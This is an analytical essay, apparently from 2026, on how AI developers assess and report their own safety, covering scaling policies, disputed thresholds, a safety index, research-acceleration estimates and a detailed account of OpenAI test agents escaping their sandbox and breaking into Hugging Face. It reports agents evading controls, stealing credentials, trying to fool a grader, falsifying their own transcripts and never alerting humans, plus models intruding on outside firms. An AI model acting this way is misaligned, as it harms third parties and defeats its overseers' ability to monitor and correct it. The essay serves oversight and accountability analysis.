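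Even critics give Anthropic some credit for candour. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he prefers that it do so openly rather than silently. Williams and Freund also came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might. He is right, but this means the original pledge was always worth less than many people thought.

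Version 3.0 may well make Anthropic's assessments more honest while making its promises weaker. Admitting that a model is dangerous no longer commits the company to a pause, so the company has less reason to deny the danger. It still has some reason to do so, because finding that a model dramatically speeds up AI research can lead to a compulsory outside review.

### Disputes with no referee

OpenAI kept its rule but disputed what it required. In February 2026 it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and as a precaution treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this label should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (the model itself pursuing harmful goals). According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but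 acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Gallagher reports that OpenAI also admitted having no robust way to test for it. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

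OpenAI's reading has some basis. A model that loses track of a long task has fewer opportunities to do damage on its own initiative, and people do write rules that fail to express what they meant. But if the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI cannot reliably measure, the company can always say that the condition has not been met. A court may read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Here, no outside body had the power to settle the dispute before the release, so OpenAI's interpretation of its own rule prevailed.

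A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, but a company can still dispute which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

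Google and the Midas Project disagreed about whether a product was new. Google's safety framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning, that scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the older model's evaluations applied, but also said that Google had tested Deep Think further and found it safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which is plausible but not proven.

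These accounts come from an organisation that exists to catch companies breaking their promises, so they are not a fair sample of how often companies keep them. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a good example of a company keeping its promises. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level. It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

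This verdict is more credible because it went against OpenAI's commercial interest, as did the later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI would have struggled to deny Astra's abilities so soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and customers may take "Critical" as a boast. Outsiders also tested the model, but OpenAI decided whether the safeguards were good enough for a release, and it had an interest in deciding that they were.

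### What outside readers found in the reports

Most outsiders can judge these decisions only from what the developer publishes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how much three developers disclosed about their chemical and biological tests. It covers the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed then available. It compares the disclosures about each test with STREAM, a reporting standard that calls for details such as how many questions the test had, how human experts scored, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

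For most tests, two of the researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then met to resolve disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent their findings to the companies for comment. McCaslin, one of the researchers, was also the lead author of STREAM, the standard they applied. STREAM appeared after the three reports, so the companies had not seen it when they wrote them.

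Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 were met in full. The accounts of individual tests did much worse. OpenAI's account of a test on laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, but its account of another biology test met only 8 of 22. No test in Anthropic's report met more than 11 of 23, and none in Google's met more than 5 of 19. All three companies failed the remaining 7 of the 23 criteria. None printed a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

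Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. It had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI did not conceal this, since it had disclosed the format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

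A company can document a test well and still draw a conclusion that the test doesn't support. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. On three of its four knowledge and troubleshooting tests, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts, but OpenAI did not explain why it still placed the model below its High threshold. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon, but published only six multiple-choice results. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of its two new models, by citing thresholds that it mostly did not explain.

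A low score is also poor evidence of safety if the developer did not try hard enough to get a high one. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, and on one set the model's performance rose from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind recalculated its only AI research score to allow for several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyber skills, so the company's conclusion was right, but its tests could not support it. The companies may also have had better reasons in private than they gave in public, but readers would have to trust them on that, and the reports were supposed to remove the need for such trust.

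The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic admitted that its biology tests could establish neither low nor high risk, which was franker than the 2025 reports had been, and Williams and Freund say no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. However, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex put an important qualification 29 pages in. The complaint about unclear conclusions also persists. In July, outside reviewers were still asking OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

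### Grades from a campaigner

That request came from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and keeps the individual grades confidential.

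| Company | Score | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

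Small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI's grade fell to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the usual boundary for a C+. The gap between Anthropic and the bottom three is far too large to explain this way.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades for judging self-written rules. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause. They urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the internal Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release over executives' objections. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's.

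Mistral, the French company in last place, told Axios that the index penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Its customers can download a model's weights and add whatever controls they need, and Mistral considers outside scrutiny of open models safer than letting a few companies decide in private. The objection has some force, because one indicator concerns protecting safeguards from later retraining, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework, and the reviewers criticised Mistral for lacking one. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and received no answer, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

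The four companies that did not answer the survey took the bottom four places. Companies with little to report may be less inclined to answer, but not answering also lowers the grade directly, because answering the survey is one of the indicators.

The institute also has a stake in the result. It campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Axios notes that several reviewers share its concerns, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who was warning about AI at a United Nations conference that week. Two indicators measure a company's stance on safety regulation and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks partly for disagreeing with the institute's politics.

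A campaigner for regulation benefits from low grades, much as a developer benefits from finding its own system safe. Consistently harsh grading would lower every company's score but affect their ranking less, so the index supports ranking Anthropic's safety practices above xAI's more strongly than it supports giving Anthropic a C+. The reviewers also graded mainly from documents, many written by the companies, so a developer that describes its precautions well could outrank one that takes better precautions but says little about them.

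## The Hugging Face breach: the company's account and the outside investigation

Graders who work from published documents learn little about failures that a company never wrote up. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a report on the breach on 26 August, and three outside researchers published another the same day. Readers could compare OpenAI's account of its own failure with one by people who had seen many of the same records.

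### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, because it wanted to see the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

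Starting on 8 July, agents got around OpenAI's controls, reached the internet and left messages for one another in a software service that OpenAI ran for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July by exploiting flaws in its systems and using login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

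Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence (Willison, 2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, in a post whose title presented the two companies as partners addressing a "security incident".

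### Scale and apparent motive

OpenAI's report describes the breach by what the agents reached, but does not give the number of agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, provide a count in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

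Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. Participation on this scale suggests a general tendency rather than a quirk of the test. But nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so it is better evidence about that model than about AI agents in general.

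The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents were cheating by trying to steal the solutions to their tasks from Hugging Face. Fortune (2026), reporting in July on Hugging Face's post-mortem, gave the same explanation.

METR concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer they expected to face. They had little use for stolen answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within four hours. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

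METR's evidence for this is good but not conclusive. It looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 showed interest in both. When an AI model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and thinks the two motives are often hard to tell apart. OpenAI also acknowledges that agents tried to deceive the automated grader, but does not give this as the reason for the attack.

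The disagreement affects which remedy would work. A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by hiding the answers better, but that would not stop agents that already have the answers from trying to deceive the grader. In that case, the developer would also have to worry about whether its records of the agents' behaviour were genuine.

METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning and actions. Every case it saw was a small and obvious test, but it could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are different from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, but neither team addressed the discrepancy. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreed terms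 did not include checking it.

### Failures of oversight

OpenAI's report gives a fuller and more damaging account of the company's own mistakes than the outsiders' report does. OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

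Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand the message board's significance at the time, and that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a weak excuse for 27 June, because the responders had already identified the message board and the run behind it two weeks before the break-in.

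OpenAI also found part of the cause in its own training. Models had earned rewards after cheating, and cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. METR could not have found the cause in training, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. This suggests that a frank self-assessment can reveal more than an outside review with narrow terms. Yet OpenAI also calls the breach an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That description is hard to reconcile with its finding that training had rewarded similar behaviour for some time.

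METR's agreement also excluded OpenAI's claims about its repairs, which most needed an outside check. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both claims may be true, but OpenAI expanded its monitoring after it knew what this attack looked like, so success on the same attack is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and OpenAI now expects them to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist its lawyers.

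### What the reports left out

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. METR partly filled this gap by reporting that OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another route. METR also printed many of the agents' messages, whereas OpenAI quoted one short request from May and otherwise gave a made-up example.

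METR's account stops at 13 July, the end of the period OpenAI set. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's report, agents were still breaking into the company's own infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security tools. METR also did not examine whether the agents had attacked other targets for unrelated reasons, or whether they would have done something worse in different circumstances.

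Some basic facts remain uncertain. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. But OpenAI found that its models had never solved 22% of the tasks, which would normally mean that at most 22% are impossible. The creators may have overestimated, or some answers OpenAI counted as correct may have come from cheating. Nobody has explained why many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The attack had largely subsided by the time Hugging Face cut the agents off, and OpenAI had not yet noticed it.

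### How the outside investigation worked

OpenAI invited the investigators in and agreed with them on 29 July that they would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. METR had recently argued that a full investigation should also trace the causes in training and judge the developer's planned fixes, and acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The agreement allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

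At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected. They asked for more and received another 200 or so, along with the full contents of the message board late on the final day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 August for two more days. They took 15 messages about the attack and tried to find the agents that had written them, but at first found only three in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected about 1,200 transcripts with a simple search, similar to one METR had proposed, and invited the investigators back for another two days.

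On this third visit, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other assessors could copy this method because it measures how much evidence is missing without requiring them to trust the company's selection.

The investigators discovered the falsified records only on the third visit. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, the public would have had a much less detailed report and no sign that the agents had altered some of the evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for granting the extra time and data, but it could have refused both.

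The investigators did not have access to some records. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves. They could request data and question staff, and they spoke at some length with nine researchers.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. Their private draft had included more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30, so they paraphrased others. METR kept the right to say on the first page whether these redactions mattered, and it wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

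OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

### An AI model as the main reader

Three people could not have read all the material. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would total nearly a billion words. Reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need more than 30 years of ordinary working days to finish. The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading and checked samples of the results by hand.

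These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The investigators expect the report still contains errors they have not found.

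GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine maintenance, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but says it might not have noticed if it had lied.

Some of these findings are therefore more reliable than others. The figure of 1,200 agents comes from a plain text search, while the figure of 700 attackers and the breakdown of motives depend on Sol's judgment. The least reliable finding, and the most reassuring, is that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans as opposed to automated checks. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, but an AI reader that interprets other agents' behavior too charitably could easily miss such reasoning.

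### What the public would otherwise have known

OpenAI's security tool raised the alarm on 19 July because of activity inside the company, and staff would probably have found the stolen credentials without reading Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face's evidence then firmly linked the breach to OpenAI's agents, a connection that had only been suspected. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI might still have worked out what had happened, but only OpenAI could have told anyone.

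Without OpenAI's consent, the public would still have known about an attack on Hugging Face and might eventually have learned where it came from, because the evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. But Hugging Face could not have seen most of the message board, the agents' reasoning or the warnings OpenAI had received in May and June. The warnings, which are among the most important facts in the case, became public only because OpenAI chose to publish them.

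Most of the timeline and the account of OpenAI's errors would probably still have appeared without the outside team. But the public would not have learned how many agents were involved or that some transcripts were false, and would have missed most of the evidence that the agents were trying to fool a scorer. OpenAI says the outsiders' work also informed its own analysis, so its report might have been weaker without them.

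### Disclosure by choice

Anthropic's case shows how long such an incident can stay hidden. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, beginning in April. Nobody had detected the intrusions at the time. The models took data from one organisation and left malware at another. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) attributes the intrusions to a contractor who mistakenly gave a test environment internet access. Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions on 30 July, and Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth.

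Freedman and Hadfield also mention a later incident at Meta, and argue that the public knows about all these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. That fairly describes Anthropic's case, where the company whose models had done the damage gave the first public account, but it isn't quite right about OpenAI, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

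Being caught hiding an incident can lose a developer more business than admitting it. In that case, even a developer that cared only about its business would disclose the incident if it thought exposure was likely enough. By 20 July Hugging Face had an OpenAI server's name in its evidence, so exposure was likely and OpenAI's admission is weak evidence of candour. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive because its intrusions had gone unnoticed for months, although OpenAI's announcement had probably made other victims more likely to check their records. OpenAI also deserves credit for disclosing its decision on 27 June to let the run continue, which outsiders were unlikely to discover.

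The same calculation suggests that companies have the least reason to report incidents that harm no one outside the company, even when those incidents warn of something worse. The plan OpenAI published in August does not fix this, because it includes no commitment to tell the public or a regulator. It describes when staff should escalate an incident within the company and who may stop a test. It also provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but OpenAI would decide when that is.

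Freedman and Hadfield object that a system which depends on voluntary transparency "is not a safety system". They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license outside organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. But checking a framework will not necessarily uncover an incident. Anthropic had all its own records and still overlooked three intrusions until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. An outside body would therefore need access to such records, and time to search them before anyone had reported a problem.

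## How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic: two assessments

METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face breach. It then had about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to assess how much AI models were speeding up the development of their successors at Anthropic. Anthropic gave it internal data and interviews with staff.

How much AI speeds up research affects how long anyone has to prepare. If models improve twice as fast, a developer has half as long to find the dangers of one level of capability before its models reach the next. The acceleration might also compound through recursive self-improvement. Suppose the pace of progress has already doubled, and that it doubles again each time the company completes what would once have been a year's work. The next doubling takes six months, the one after it three months, and the following one six weeks,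 so the whole series fits into a year. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a "naive extrapolation" of compounding progress implies superintelligence within a year. Shortages of computing power, data or good ideas would presumably interrupt the process eventually, but nobody knows when.

Anthropic said publicly in September that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled the pace. In November, METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, and that AI was probably the main reason.

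### Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic at first relied heavily on the opinions of its staff. In its February Risk Report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk of the model automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative.

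When METR (2026) first reviewed that report in May, it objected that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately, and that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could replace a researcher. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer in a survey of 16 people, where each answer is about 6% of the total.

Later surveys gave higher numbers that were no easier to interpret. In March, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Claude Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower, The Decoder reports. By October, employees with access to the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said a few months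 earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls. One person's gain also does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The volume of code is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code as before they had coding agents. Anthropic said this was "almost certainly" an overstatement of the gain in productivity. In a July note on the METR (2026) site, one of the organisation's researchers tried to convert the figure into a gain in research output. Suppose that a researcher spent half her time coding before AI arrived, and that she now produces eight times as much code. A standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, raises the increase in code to the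 power of the share of time she used to spend on it:

gain = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Other assumptions about how code combines with the rest of her work gave gains of about 2.3 to 2.9. But models may write longer code than people. If half of the new code were padding, the real increase would be fourfold and the gain would fall to 2. Some of the researcher's colleagues at METR disagreed that the gain exceeded 2. Even a researcher who is 2.8 times as productive may have to wait as long as before for an experiment to finish.

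In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, and that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests had stopped showing improvements, Benzinga (2026) reported. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz, but did not claim that AI had doubled the pace. In the card for Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times.

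### METR's estimate

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The evidence it was free to publish consists mainly of test scores. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models had climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic had apparently made as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

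The confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores, but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Such an index also has no natural unit, so combining the benchmarks differently could stretch one part of the scale and produce a different ratio from the same results.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. They finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that. Customers and most researchers cannot test unreleased models, so they could not have corrected the card's estimate.

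METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration in progress. Anthropic's use of computing power was still growing, but no faster than before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the present acceleration, a figure that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) repeated to a wide audience. This estimate is much less reliable than the 1.9. METR stressed that it was very uncertain, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

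Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mostly as an assistant. The models could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff described "signs of life". METR found no convincing evidence that a bottleneck in computing, data or new methods would slow Anthropic within 12 months. It changed its mind about this several times as it received more detailed information, and was not confident in its final view.

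METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which makes sense given the doubts about the index. METR might be overestimating the acceleration because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It might be underestimating the acceleration if Anthropic is handing over more research tasks to AI and the pace is still rising.

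### Why the two answers can both be right

METR estimated how much faster progress had become from all causes, then guessed at AI's share of the increase. Anthropic was asking whether AI by itself had doubled the pace. If the rate of progress rises from 1 to 2 and AI causes 60% of the increase, AI's contribution alone would raise the rate to 1.6, which is less than a doubling. If AI causes 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, the rate would be 1.8.

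| Overall rate (old rate = 1) | Rate from AI alone, if AI causes 60% of the increase | Rate from AI alone, if AI causes 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The two assessments are compatible near the middle of METR's range but would conflict at the top, where AI alone would have more than doubled the pace.

This additive split is only an illustration. Causes of faster research probably multiply one another's effects, since a better model helps more when it has more computing power. If the 80% share applied to multiplied effects, AI alone would account for a rate of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Neither calculation is clearly more correct than the other.

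METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026), rather than treating the disagreement as a matter of definitions.

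### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra replied on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have met it already. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

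In Cotra's summary of the July version of the policy, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities advance at twice "the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI R&D". It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

Under that wording, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if progress is twice as fast and AI is plausibly the main reason, even though AI alone might have made progress only 1.8 times as fast. A defender of Anthropic could reply that "due to AI" in the threshold's name means that AI must account for a full doubling.

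The word "expect" also supports Cotra's argument. Anthropic does not need to wait for a doubling to show up in its data if it already foresees one, and saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold comes close to admitting that it does. But "may" is weaker than "expect", and companies word their warnings to investors cautiously.

Anthropic has a stronger argument about what METR measured. The threshold concerns overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which models may be learning faster than messier work. The baselines also differ. If AI was already speeding up research by 2025, METR's baseline includes some of that speedup, and the true increase is larger than a factor of 2. If Anthropic made faster progress in an earlier period without much help from AI, the increase is smaller.

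Anthropic's February version measured a doubling against the 2018–2024 pace. The fastest sustained rate in a period cannot be lower than the average, so the July wording seems to set a higher threshold, unless Anthropic meant the fastest rate all along.

The published measurements would fit a true figure of 1.7 as well as one of 2.3, so Anthropic has to make a judgment. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, make the final decisions on its Risk Reports. METR, which can only publish its opinion, thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold", but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

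It is hard to say which answer would suit Anthropic better. Crossing the threshold can lead to a compulsory outside review and would strengthen calls for the company to slow down. But Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq two weeks after METR's report, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before. The usual suspicion that a developer will play down what its tests find is therefore weaker here than it would be for a dangerous ability in biology, which has no such appeal to investors.

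The compulsory review would also have been less of a burden than it sounds, since Anthropic had already given METR access voluntarily. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review too, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy. By 24 November TechCrunch had published an article, which Marketplace listed, with a headline about Anthropic warning that it was very close to AI that builds itself. The headline does not show whether the warning came from the promised analysis or from the S-1, and it is not a formal ruling on the threshold.

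### What Anthropic removed

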